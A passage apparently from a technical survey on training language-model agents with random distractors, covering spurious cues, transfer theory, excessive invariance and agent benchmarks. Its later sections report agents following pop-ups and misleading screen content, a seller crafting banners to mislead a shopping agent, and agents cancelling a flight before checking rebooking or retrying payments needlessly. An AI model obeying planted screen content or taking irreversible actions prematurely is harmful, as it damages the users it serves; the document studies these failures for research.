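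At test time, $A$ is intact but $B$ is reversed, so $B$ equals $-y$ plus noise. The original model computes $\tfrac14(y+y-y+\text{noise})$. With Gaussian noise, the sum of the three noise terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt3$, so the sign is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt3)\approx 72\%$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The randomized model computes $\tfrac13(y-y+\text{noise})$. The label cancels, so the sign is right with probability 50%.

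The same calculation gives the accuracy, in per cent, for other tests.

| Test | Nothing randomized | $A$ randomized | $A$ and $B$ randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96 | 92 | 84 |
| $A$ reversed | 72 | 92 | 84 |
| $B$ reversed | 72 | 50 | 84 |
| Both reversed | 28 | 50 | 84 |

Randomizing the spurious cue $A$ stops it from misleading the model but makes the model rely more on $B$, another spurious cue. The model also loses some of its protection against a failure of $B$, because $A$ was still right when only $B$ failed. Randomization makes the model rely more on the real signal too, so it does better when both cues fail.

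This shift happens only if $B$ predicted the label during training. A decoy tool that never led to a reward would already have a weight of 0, and randomizing something else wouldn't change that.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made pictures of cars, each with a background and another object beside the car, and trained classifiers to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. One method they tested resamples the training pictures to break the link between a chosen cue and the label. The table shows percentage accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and how many percentage points it changed when a cue was mismatched.

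| Cue balanced in training | Usual mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the background tripled the accuracy lost to a wrong object, and balancing the object quadrupled the accuracy lost to a wrong background. The loss when both cues were wrong shrank, as it did in the small model. Balancing both cues solved most of the problem but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, probably because only 0.25% of the training pictures had both cues wrong. Another method that used labels for both cues kept 89% accuracy and lost at most 2.2 points to wrong cues.

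The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark, and adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training with varied backgrounds, the increase was 36 points, which Li and colleagues count as greater reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the 6-point difference comes from three pictures.

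The shift doesn't depend on noisy features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training finds the smallest weights that do. Suppose a real feature and two spurious ones all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each. Without the first spurious feature, the other two get a weight of 1 each. In an experiment on celebrity photographs, a network trained to detect lipstick became less robust to earrings when the researchers removed hair colour as a cue.

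Li and colleagues got their best overall result by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that identifies the alteration and favours the matching layer. This network scored 96.7% on the usual mix and lost at most 5.9 points. It is close to a deliberate collection of filters and works well when the designer knows every cue in advance. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) points out that a designer's list may miss the shortcuts that a particular model uses.

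### Is the new environment close to the training ones?

A common explanation for successful transfer is coverage, meaning that training helps in a new environment if it is within or close to the training distribution. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee.

The setting has $M$ simulated environments, one of which behaves exactly like the real one, though nobody knows which. Each attempt lasts $H$ steps and earns a reward of at most 1 per step. A policy's loss in an environment is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Domain randomization picks the policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ with the highest average return over all $M$ environments, which also has the lowest average loss.

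Suppose there is some policy $\hat\pi$ that loses at most $C$ in every environment. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{loss}_i(\pi_{\text{DR}})\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{loss}_i(\hat\pi)\;\le\;MC$$

No loss can be negative, so the loss in any single environment, including the real one, is at most $MC$. The factor $M$ arises because the agent is trained on the average loss. With 50 environments and $C=2$, the average loss is at most 2, but the loss in the real environment could be 100 if the loss in every other environment is zero.

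The researchers then construct a policy $\hat\pi$ that explores to learn about its environment while it acts. This leads to the bound

$$\text{loss}=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor and $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. If an attempt lasts four times as long, the bound roughly doubles, so the loss per step halves. Doubling the number of environments makes the bound almost three times as large. When every pair of environments differs clearly somewhere, the policy can work out which one it is in, and the bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$.

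This argument depends on the agent having memory. Suppose a robot must press one of two identical buttons 100 times. The left button works in one environment and the right in the other, and the robot briefly sees whether each press worked. Without memory, it averages 50 successes over the two environments, whatever rule it follows. With memory, it can guess once and then repeat or switch, which averages 99.5. The Rubik's Cube hand used its memory in a similar way. A language-model agent has a similar memory while its earlier steps are still in the text it reads. Memory helps mainly with faults, though, because an agent can act correctly despite a pure distractor without identifying it.

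Real parameters such as friction can take infinitely many values, so the chance of drawing exactly the right one is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues derive

$$\text{loss}=O\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\,\mathcal N)}}{\nu_\varepsilon}+L\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $\nu_\varepsilon$ is the probability that a random draw is within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real environment. $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the policy's return changes with distance, and $d_e$ and $\mathcal N$ measure how complex the set of environments is.

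The division by $\nu_\varepsilon$ explains why wider randomization isn't always better. If a trainer draws ten properties independently, and each has a 50% chance of being close to its real value, all ten are close in only about one draw in a thousand. If training never comes near the real environment, $\nu_\varepsilon$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent trained on advertisements and tested on pop-up windows may be in this position, though it might still succeed.

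One remedy is to fit the distribution of training environments to data recorded from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that the fitted distribution converges on the true environment as the amount of data grows. Their proof requires that the simulator can reproduce the real system and that no other distribution of environments fits the data equally well.

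The bounds also depend on the strong assumptions that training finds the best policy for the average and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption fails when an agent buys the wrong shirt and can't return it. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, as it would if the agent failed at every step.

The bounds are also far too loose for language-model agents. If the hidden constant and $D$ are both 1, then with ten environments the first bound is lower than the worst possible loss only when an attempt lasts about 12,000 steps. Liu and colleagues stopped attempts after 50 steps when measuring how long their agents' tasks took. The theory therefore helps show what transfer depends on, but it can't predict how much will occur.

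### Does the same response solve both problems?

One explanation is that resistance transfers when a new distraction looks like those seen in training. This accounts for much of the transfer between image corruptions, where training on one corruption helped with similar ones. It doesn't easily explain why ToolRL-DR retried more often after errors, since it had never trained on an error message. Another explanation is that resistance transfers between two families of distractions when the same response solves both.

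Lv and colleagues' results fit this account. Practice with renamed tools helped agents when tools had to be called in a different order, probably because reading the tool descriptions helps with both. Practice with redirection messages hardly helped agents refuse impossible tasks, because they should try again after a redirection message but stop when a task is impossible.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, similarity between tasks was also a poor guide to transfer. The ALFWorld household and the SciWorld laboratory both involve finding and handling objects in rooms. But an agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in SciWorld 10.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% after training on Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles. The researchers suggest that Sokoban preserves more skill because it demands longer plans. Doubling the length of the Sokoban training raised the gain on Sokoban from 36 to 68 points,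 and it still preserved more skill in other environments than training in ALFWorld or WebShop did.

WebShop tasks take the fewest steps, yet training in WebShop led to the best result in SciWorld, 13.8%, so planning can't be the whole explanation. All of these scores were below the agent's earlier score of 18.0%, so they mainly measure how much skill it kept.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. In the theorem, two environments are close if the policy earns nearly the same return in both. A typing error and a server failure look different, but they could be close if persistence solves both. This definition preserves the coverage account but makes it circular, because nobody can measure the distance without first testing the policy. The account makes predictions only when the distance is measured without testing the policy, as with the measure Mintun and colleagues computed for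 image corruptions before training on them.

### What the model can learn and what it already knows

Training on one family of distractions can't help with another that the model can't handle at all. Zhou and colleagues gave this explanation for decoy tools, where even training on them directly didn't reduce the robustness gap. Their results for models of different sizes support it. The table shows the robustness gap in percentage points for three series of models.

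| Series and number of parameters | Decoy tools | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 17.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 10.4 | 37.7 |
| MUA-RL, 8 billion | 15.6 | 22.9 |
| MUA-RL, 14 billion | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL, 32 billion | −1.0 | 21.8 |
| LoopTool, 8 billion | 17.3 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool, 32 billion | 12.0 | 39.6 |

In all three series, decoy tools hurt larger models less, but larger models were not consistently better at handling runtime errors. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the overall trend is more informative than any single difference. Resisting decoy tools may therefore depend on capacity, while recovering from errors seems to depend more on training. Training a large model on decoy tools would test this directly. If capacity limits the small model, the same training should help the large one.

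A model may already resist a family of distractions before this training begins. Zhou and colleagues found that typing errors and reworded text lowered scores by less than 5 points for each of the 21 models they tested. Holding this family out of training would reveal little about transfer, because the models have almost no room to improve on it.

Earlier training also affects which skills survive. Liu and colleagues' second starting model lost 4 to 5 points in Sokoban after training in WebShop or ALFWorld, while their first lost nothing. Only the second had begun with supervised training, on recordings from the other three environments.

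Liu and colleagues conclude that supervised training protects skills in the environments it covers but makes other skills easier to lose. The recordings for WebShop and ALFWorld were the original model's own attempts, including the failures, so exposure alone seems to have been enough to protect those skills. The evidence that other skills become easier to lose is weaker, because it comes from one environment and differences of about 5 points.

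A distractor experiment may give a different result with another starting model, because much of the benefit can come from preserving skills the model already had.

### Do more families produce a general skill?

The three-input model extends to ten spurious cues and one real signal. If $m$ features still predict the label in training, each gets a weight of $1/(m+1)$. The table shows percentage accuracy as the trainer randomizes more of the cues.

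| Cues randomized in training | Nothing changed | Tenth cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9+ | 99.7 |
| Five of the others | 99.3 | 95 |
| Eight of the others | 96 | 72 |
| All nine others | 92 | 50 |
| All ten | 84 | 84 |

Each family added to training makes this model more vulnerable to the one left out, until the trainer includes that one too. A linear model is the worst case, because nothing it learns about one cue can apply to another. A language model might learn a rule that covers many families, such as checking every tool's description against the request. Training on more families should make such a rule more likely, because memorizing a separate reaction to each becomes harder. We can't tell from the theory which effect is stronger.

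Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report the clearest experiment on the number of environments in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 environments, which are programs that each generate endless problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku or finding an integral, and check the answers. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 others. All four models were more accurate on the held-out environments when they had trained on more environments.

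One environment can already supply unlimited problems, so the benefit came from the variety of environments rather than the amount of data. Training on all 400 environments also improved results on tests from other sources. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.4 points across six tests of mathematics, coding and logic, while continuing its original training gained only 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing.

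Each environment became harder whenever a model solved 90% of the hardest problems it was given. By the end, the environments had reached levels between 0 and 12. When the researchers instead drew difficulty from a fixed range of 0 to 20, the models did worse even though that range included all of those levels, because too many of the problems were too easy or too hard to learn from.

These environments are reasoning tasks rather than distractor families, and one team built both the training and the test environments. A model trained on 256 environments is more likely to have practised something similar to a held-out one. Coverage could therefore explain the trend just as well as a general skill could.

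*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments. The model trained on the artificial problems did better on mathematics, which neither model had trained on. This also suggests that training in more environments helps transfer, but the two sets of problems differed in kind as well as variety, so the number of environments may not be the cause.

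Many researchers now expect variety in training environments to matter for language-model agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns if their environments are too alike. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more data from the same few environments won't prepare agents for new rules. Neither argument is specifically about distractors.

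The evidence on whether more distractor families help is limited and mixed. Among image classifiers, training methods that used a wider range of image changes kept more of their benefit on corruptions unlike those changes. But in Lv and colleagues' test with the order of the tools reversed, adding two other kinds of perturbation to training with renamed tools improved the result by less than a point, so renaming alone produced nearly all of the gain. No experiment with agents has yet increased the number of distractor families step by step, as Zeng and colleagues did with reasoning tasks.

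### Tests that would separate the explanations

Situations that look alike usually call for the same behaviour, so a useful test needs cases where only one of these holds. Suppose an agent trains on many timeout messages, and calling the tool again always works. It then faces two new situations. In one, the tool returns a blank page, and trying again works. In the other, the agent receives a notice, in the same format as the timeout messages, that the tool has been permanently withdrawn, so it should stop trying.

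| What the agent learned | Blank page | Tool withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction to the look of the messages | Little improvement | Keeps retrying |
| A habit of retrying | Retries and succeeds | Keeps retrying |
| How to judge what a result means for the task | Retries and succeeds | Stops |

The blank page separates a reaction to appearance from the other two, and the withdrawn tool separates a habit from judgement.

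The comparison should include the original model, to show whether the agent learned the response during training or already had it. Repeating the experiment with larger models would help show whether capacity is the limit.

Detecting a shift in reliance from one spurious cue to another requires a different test. The trainer could build two versions of WebShop, one where a "bestseller" badge usually marks the right product and one where the badge appears at random. Both versions would randomize the position of the banners. If randomizing the banners makes agents more vulnerable to misplaced badges only in the first version, the cause is a shift in reliance.

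## Can an agent learn to ignore too much?

Training with distractors rewards an agent for ignoring part of what it reads, which becomes a problem when that part matters. If a shopping agent has learned to skip the banners in WebShop, it will buy the shirt a customer wants even when a banner carries the manufacturer's recall notice for that shirt.

Reward alone can produce this habit. Suppose every page has one banner, and a share $q$ of the banners matter. One agent reads them all and acts correctly on those that matter, but 5% of the irrelevant ones mislead it. Another agent skips every banner, so it fails only when a banner matters. The first succeeds in $1-0.05(1-q)$ of its attempts and the second in $1-q$. Reading succeeds more often only if $q$ is above about 4.8%. When all the banners are distractors, $q$ is zero and training favours skipping.

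### Warnings that agents miss

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when they should stop. In one task, the user asks the agent to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version, then write a briefing based on it. The file's metadata lists the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. The agent should report the conflict instead of writing the briefing. An agent trained with irrelevant timestamps and codes in tool outputs could easily miss the conflict, because a version number looks much like them.

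The test has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Random choices would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Newer models may do better.

Some agents, asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat was available. The test compares finished models without varying their training, so it doesn't show that distractor training caused these failures.

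Agents can also overlook useful information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete task solutions where agents would find them. In 97.5% of its attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would display the solution, but it ran the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

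When agents didn't use a leaked answer, the researchers had another model examine their reasoning, and it typically found no mention of the answer. Declining to use the answer could have been reasonable, but the reasoning usually gave no sign that the agents had made that choice. They could understand the answer, since they used it when it appeared in the user's request.

Narrow training may make this worse. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld used the solution there in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for a model fine-tuned on a broader range of computer tasks. The difference is small, but it suggests that an agent can learn to overlook unexpected information without any training on distractors.

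### The trade-off in image classifiers

Vision researchers call this failure excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes nuisance changes, which leave the correct label the same, from semantic changes, which alter it. A classifier should ignore nuisance changes and respond to semantic ones.

Researchers built a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Some of these numbers determine the label, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the numbers that determine the label from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. Each resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gave the first. Ordinary training caused this because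 it rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, not for using all of it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that training for robustness can add to the problem. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for image $x$ and $O(x)$ the label people would give. Starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly, a small change to $x'$ can expose two opposite errors:

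- **Too sensitive:** $f(x')\neq f(x)$, although $O(x')=O(x)$.
- **Too invariant:** $f(x')=f(x)$, although $O(x')\neq O(x)$.

Robustness training commonly teaches a classifier to keep its answer under every change up to some size $\varepsilon$. The size of the smallest change that alters the correct label is, slightly simplified,

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\neq O(x)\}$$

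The trade-off appears when some harmless change is larger than $\varepsilon^*$. Training with $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon^*$ doesn't cover that change, so the classifier may still react to it, but raising $\varepsilon$ above $\varepsilon^*$ teaches the classifier to ignore a change that matters.

In text, a short addition can change the meaning more than a long one. Adding "not" to a sentence takes four characters, including the space, while an advertisement may take a hundred. An agent that ignores every addition of up to a hundred characters will also ignore "not". A better measure of size would always rank harmless changes as smaller than harmful ones, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

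They tested the trade-off on handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit and copied over as few pixels as it could to change which digit people would see. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. For 55 of the 100 altered images, at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. The successful changes affected about 26 pixels on average.

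The researchers then gave six classifiers the images whose labels had changed. The classifier without robustness training agreed with people on 80% of them, while the five robust ones agreed on only 27% to 58%. On unaltered digits, all six agreed with people 99% of the time.

Another classifier was mathematically proven to keep giving the original label for 87% of the test images, even if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was correct, but changes within that limit can turn one digit into another. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them.

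Distractor training is usually more selective than this. A trainer who uses only perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged never directly rewards an agent for ignoring a change that matters. Randomizing irrelevant features can even help. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to robustness training, the classifiers agreed with people more often, though still less often than the classifier without robustness training. But an agent may still learn a broader rule than the trainer intended, such as skipping everything that looks like a banner.

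### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar trade-off in language models trained on text with words randomly replaced by synonyms. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and replacing a word with a synonym should rarely change the answer.

They then searched for synonym replacements that made a model change a correct answer, and for single-antonym replacements that left its answer unchanged when it should have changed. For example, one model still labelled a statement about employers as following from the original text after "employers" was changed to "employee". The table shows the results for a model called BERT, in per cent.

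| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Random synonyms | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Training on synonyms made BERT much more resistant to harmless changes but somewhat worse at noticing important ones. For a second model, RoBERTa, the failure rate on antonyms rose more, from 55.9% to 67.2%.

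The last row shows the effect of training on both kinds of change. This method makes the model's internal descriptions of a sentence and its synonym version more alike, and makes the description of the antonym version more different. Antonym failures fell well below their original level without any loss of ordinary accuracy. But the model lost more than half of the protection against synonyms that training on synonyms alone had provided.

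The antonym figures are approximate, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the right answer. The same procedure also generated the antonyms for both training and testing, so the improvement may not extend to other important changes, such as a new date or a missing condition.

### When training without noise works better

Noise can also keep an agent from learning the task well. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents in noisy versions of Atari games, one trained in the noisy game and the other in the original game without noise. The name comes from tennis, where a player might master the strokes more easily indoors, away from the wind.

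The researchers changed each game's transition function, which gives the probability of every possible next state after an action. They added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5 to these probabilities, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. Moves that had been impossible, such as a ghost in Pac-Man jumping across the board, could now happen. Because they drew new noise before every game, this was a form of domain randomization.

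The researchers made 60 variants of three games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They trained each agent for 1,000 games and averaged the results over 500 agents. In six Pac-Man variants with a ghost that tends to follow the player, the agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels. These agents also scored higher in some variants of Pong and Breakout, and in some games with more meaningful changes, such as a different way of moving the computer's paddle.

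The paper reports the effect in "several cases" and gives no total. Zewe (2025) describes it as consistent in an MIT news article, *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*. But the paper also includes cases where the agent trained with noise did better, including one with a different Pac-Man layout and a ghost that moved at random.

Agents that trained in the noisy game and still lost there to agents trained without noise had not found the best policy for that game, since no other policy can beat it there. Bono and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing all the state-action pairs that each agent had tried. The agent trained without noise did as well or better when both had tried nearly the same pairs, but the agent trained with noise tended to win when their experience differed more, presumably because the other had never practised some of the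 situations it now faced.

One statistic seems to contradict this explanation. The paper defines the reward gap as the score of the agent trained without noise minus the score of the agent trained with noise. It reports that this gap correlates positively with the difference in exploration (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong). The explanation predicts a negative correlation, so the paper may have reversed the subtraction.

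The finding may not carry over to language-model agents. The main experiments used agents that store a separate value for each state and action, so they can't apply what they learn in one state to another. The noise also changed the consequences of actions, so it was more like a tool fault than a distractor. But the finding is consistent with NoisyAgent's poor results when every rollout contained noise.

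### Retry, switch or stop

An agent can also become too persistent. After ToolRL-DR's randomized training, for example, the model made more correct second calls but also more wrong ones. A needless retry can do damage. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, a second attempt may charge the customer twice.

*Bench2Robust* separates three situations that call for different responses. If the original tool still works but fails occasionally, the agent should retry. If the environment blocks one tool for the whole task, the agent should switch to an equivalent one. If every route to a solution is blocked, the agent should stop and hand the customer over to a person.

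The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks for an online shop. They began with tasks that required only retrying, then added tasks that required switching and finally impossible ones. In the last phase, 30% of the tasks required only retrying, 45% required switching and 25% were impossible. Each call to a tool that wasn't blocked had a 40% chance of failing or returning corrupted data, with at most five such faults per task.

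During training, the model's prompt also included recovery notes, which listed alternative tools, the estimated chance of recovering from each error, and rules such as retrying at least once. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, on 402 new tasks with faults. The second column shows results with five added tools that offer other ways to find the same information.

| Version | Original tools | More alternatives |
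|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Trained, no notes | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Untrained, with notes | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained, with notes | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Without the notes, training raised scores by 6 to 7 points, but the notes raised them more. These scores combine tasks that require retrying with tasks that require switching, so they don't show how much training improved each one. Some extra persistence was useful. In one example, the trained model repeated a call after an error and completed the task, while the untrained model handed the customer to a person after a single error, leaving an order uncancelled.

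The effect on stopping is unknown because the final test didn't score impossible tasks. The model handed the customer over in 23.7% of attempts before training included impossible tasks, and in 33.3% in later phases. This increase doesn't show whether it stopped on the right tasks. Many of the early handovers were probably premature, since the tasks were still solvable.

The reward also gave the model little reason to stop. A failed attempt could earn up to 0.3 points for completing some of the required actions, whether the model then stopped or kept trying. Only three or more identical calls reduced this reward. The researchers did not reward stopping because that might have taught the model to give up too soon. They warn that a model trained to persist could retry too much on real services.

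Other tests can also miss this problem. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), every fault the researchers add has a workaround, so an agent that never gives up is not penalized for failing to recognize a hopeless task.

### Training on unexpected content that matters

A natural remedy is to include cases in which the unexpected content should change what the agent does. In the banner example, the agent would get more reward by skipping every banner unless more than about 5% of them mattered.

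In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on question answering. They found that irrelevant passages in the training data can teach a model to ignore relevant ones. If the passage doesn't contain the answer but training still rewards the correct answer, the model learns to rely on its memory.

Their method trains the model on four kinds of example: a relevant passage, an irrelevant passage, no passage, and a passage with its answer changed to a false one. The model should follow the passage when it contains an answer, even a false one, and otherwise give the answer it would have given before training. It must also state whether the passage was relevant. In one example, an altered passage placed two members of Pink Floyd in the Rolling Stones. The trained model followed the passage, while the original model still answered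 "Pink Floyd".

The researchers report that the method made models better at both using relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones. But an agent also needs to learn not to accept a false tool output just because it is relevant.

The evidence for agents is less complete. Lv and colleagues taught a model to refuse impossible tasks by training it on them, but they did not mix those tasks with harmless messages that looked the same. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of supervised training to make agents use unexpected information. They selected recordings that began with curious exploration, removed and restored files partway through tasks, and inserted misleading steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these made agents more likely to use the solutions they found.

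Instructions may help without further training. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that safety improves when agents are told to quit if they can't rule out harm or need more information to act safely. But such an instruction can't help an agent that overlooks a warning.

No published experiment seems to have trained agents on random distractors and important notices that look alike, then tested them on new kinds of both. WebShop would be a simple place to start. One agent could train with banners that were all advertisements, and another with the same number of banners, a fifth of them recall notices. Both could then be tested on pop-up windows, some with advertisements and some with warnings about the product. Scoring the pop-ups in pairs, as *AgentAbstain* does, would show whether the second agent had learned to tell warnings from advertisements or had only become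 more cautious.

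## Does random distraction training protect against deliberate distraction?

A trainer who adds random banners to WebShop prepares an agent for sellers who don't care how it reacts. But a seller who profits when the agent buys the wrong shirt can try many banners and keep whichever works best. Average-case training prepares an agent for distractions drawn at random, and worst-case training prepares it for the most harmful ones. The two objectives are

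$$\underbrace{\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\,R(\theta,x,\xi)\Big]}_{\text{average case}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\,R(\theta,x,\xi)\Big]}_{\text{worst case}}$$

where $x$ is a task, $R$ is the expected reward of policy $\theta$ on that task with distraction $\xi$, and $\Xi$ is the set of distractions an opponent could use. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, use an average of the first kind to measure the robustness of agents that operate computers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use the worst case for image classifiers, with errors to minimize instead of rewards to maximize.

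The agent that does best against random distractions may not do best against deliberate ones. Suppose there are 50 possible banners. One agent ignores 49 of them but always fails on the other, while a second agent fails 10% of the time whatever the banner. If the banner is chosen at random, the first agent succeeds 98% of the time and the second 90%. If a seller who knows the agents' weaknesses chooses it, the first agent never succeeds and the second still succeeds 90% of the time.

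In worst-case training, the trainer searches for a distraction that makes the current agent fail, trains the agent on it, and then searches again. The search may miss the most harmful distraction, so the agent learns to resist only distractions the search can find. Seirênes moved toward worst-case training by rewarding a model for writing hints that misled it.

### Ordinary distractions on a screen

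Agents that operate screens look at a screenshot and choose where to click or what to type. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 1,198 simulated screens with pop-ups, fake search results, invented products or misleading chat messages. GPT-4o chose a correct action 74% of the time and followed the distraction 9% of the time. Most of its other responses were invalid actions. The main results don't include the same screens without distractions, so they don't show how many errors the distractions caused.

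Giving GPT-4o a written list of the possible actions raised the rate at which it followed pop-ups from 6.5% to 26%. The list nearly eliminated invalid actions, but it also put the pop-ups' buttons next to the useful ones.

Two newer studies compare the same tasks with and without disturbances. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added 24 types of disturbance to 116 phone tasks, including notifications, advertisements, larger text and failed taps. All eight open models tested did worse, by 13 to 36 percentage points. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 types of disturbance. Six programs used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent.

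| Study | Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidReality | GUI-Owl-1.5, 2 billion parameters | 48.7 | 26.3 | 54% |
| AndroidReality | GUI-Owl-1.5, 32 billion parameters | 67.7 | 43.1 | 64% |
| AndroidReality | GUI-Owl, 7 billion parameters | 63.8 | 48.3 | 76% |
| RealGUINoise | Self-Operating Computer, web tasks | 85.6 | 71.4 | 83% |
| RealGUINoise | WebVoyager, web tasks | 31.3 | 17.9 | 57% |
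| RealGUINoise | Mobile-Agent-E, phone tasks | 40.0 | 25.7 | 64% |
| RealGUINoise | AppAgent, phone tasks | 40.0 | 8.6 | 21% |

RealGUINoise counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. All four of its programs in the table used GPT-5.5, so the large differences between them come from the tasks and from the surrounding software, which controls what the model sees and how it acts. The two phone programs had the same tasks and the same score without distractions, but AppAgent's score fell far more when distractions were added. However, there were only 35 phone tasks.

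Disturbances also made agents less safe. The program using Claude Opus 4.8 avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of undisturbed attempts but only 78.6% of disturbed ones.

In AndroidReality, message notifications lowered the average success rate of six models from 73% to 13%, though each model's score seems to come from only five tasks. Some agents correctly dismissed an interruption but then lost track of the original task. Others treated the interruption as the task. For example, when a security pop-up appeared while one agent was recording an audio clip, the agent opened the security settings and never returned to the recording.

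AndroidReality also tested a remedy that needs no training. Before each action, the model checks whether it is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something irrelevant covers the screen, and whether it is still on the right task. This reduced one agent's failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances, and from 44 to 35 without them. The checks helped about as much without disturbances, so the benefit probably comes from better self-checking in general.

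### Training on interrupted screens

Sun and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on desktops with nine kinds of disturbance. They also added a helper model that describes changes on the screen and checks for problems such as a lost network connection. The agent's success rate rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 24.2% to 27.8% without disturbances, so the robustness gap for pop-ups fell from 13.9 points to 6.3. With a changed screen resolution, the success rate rose by less than a point.

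These figures combine the effects of the training and the helper. The test also used the same nine kinds of disturbance as the training, and the training tasks came from the benchmark itself. The results therefore don't show resistance to unfamiliar distractions, even ordinary ones.

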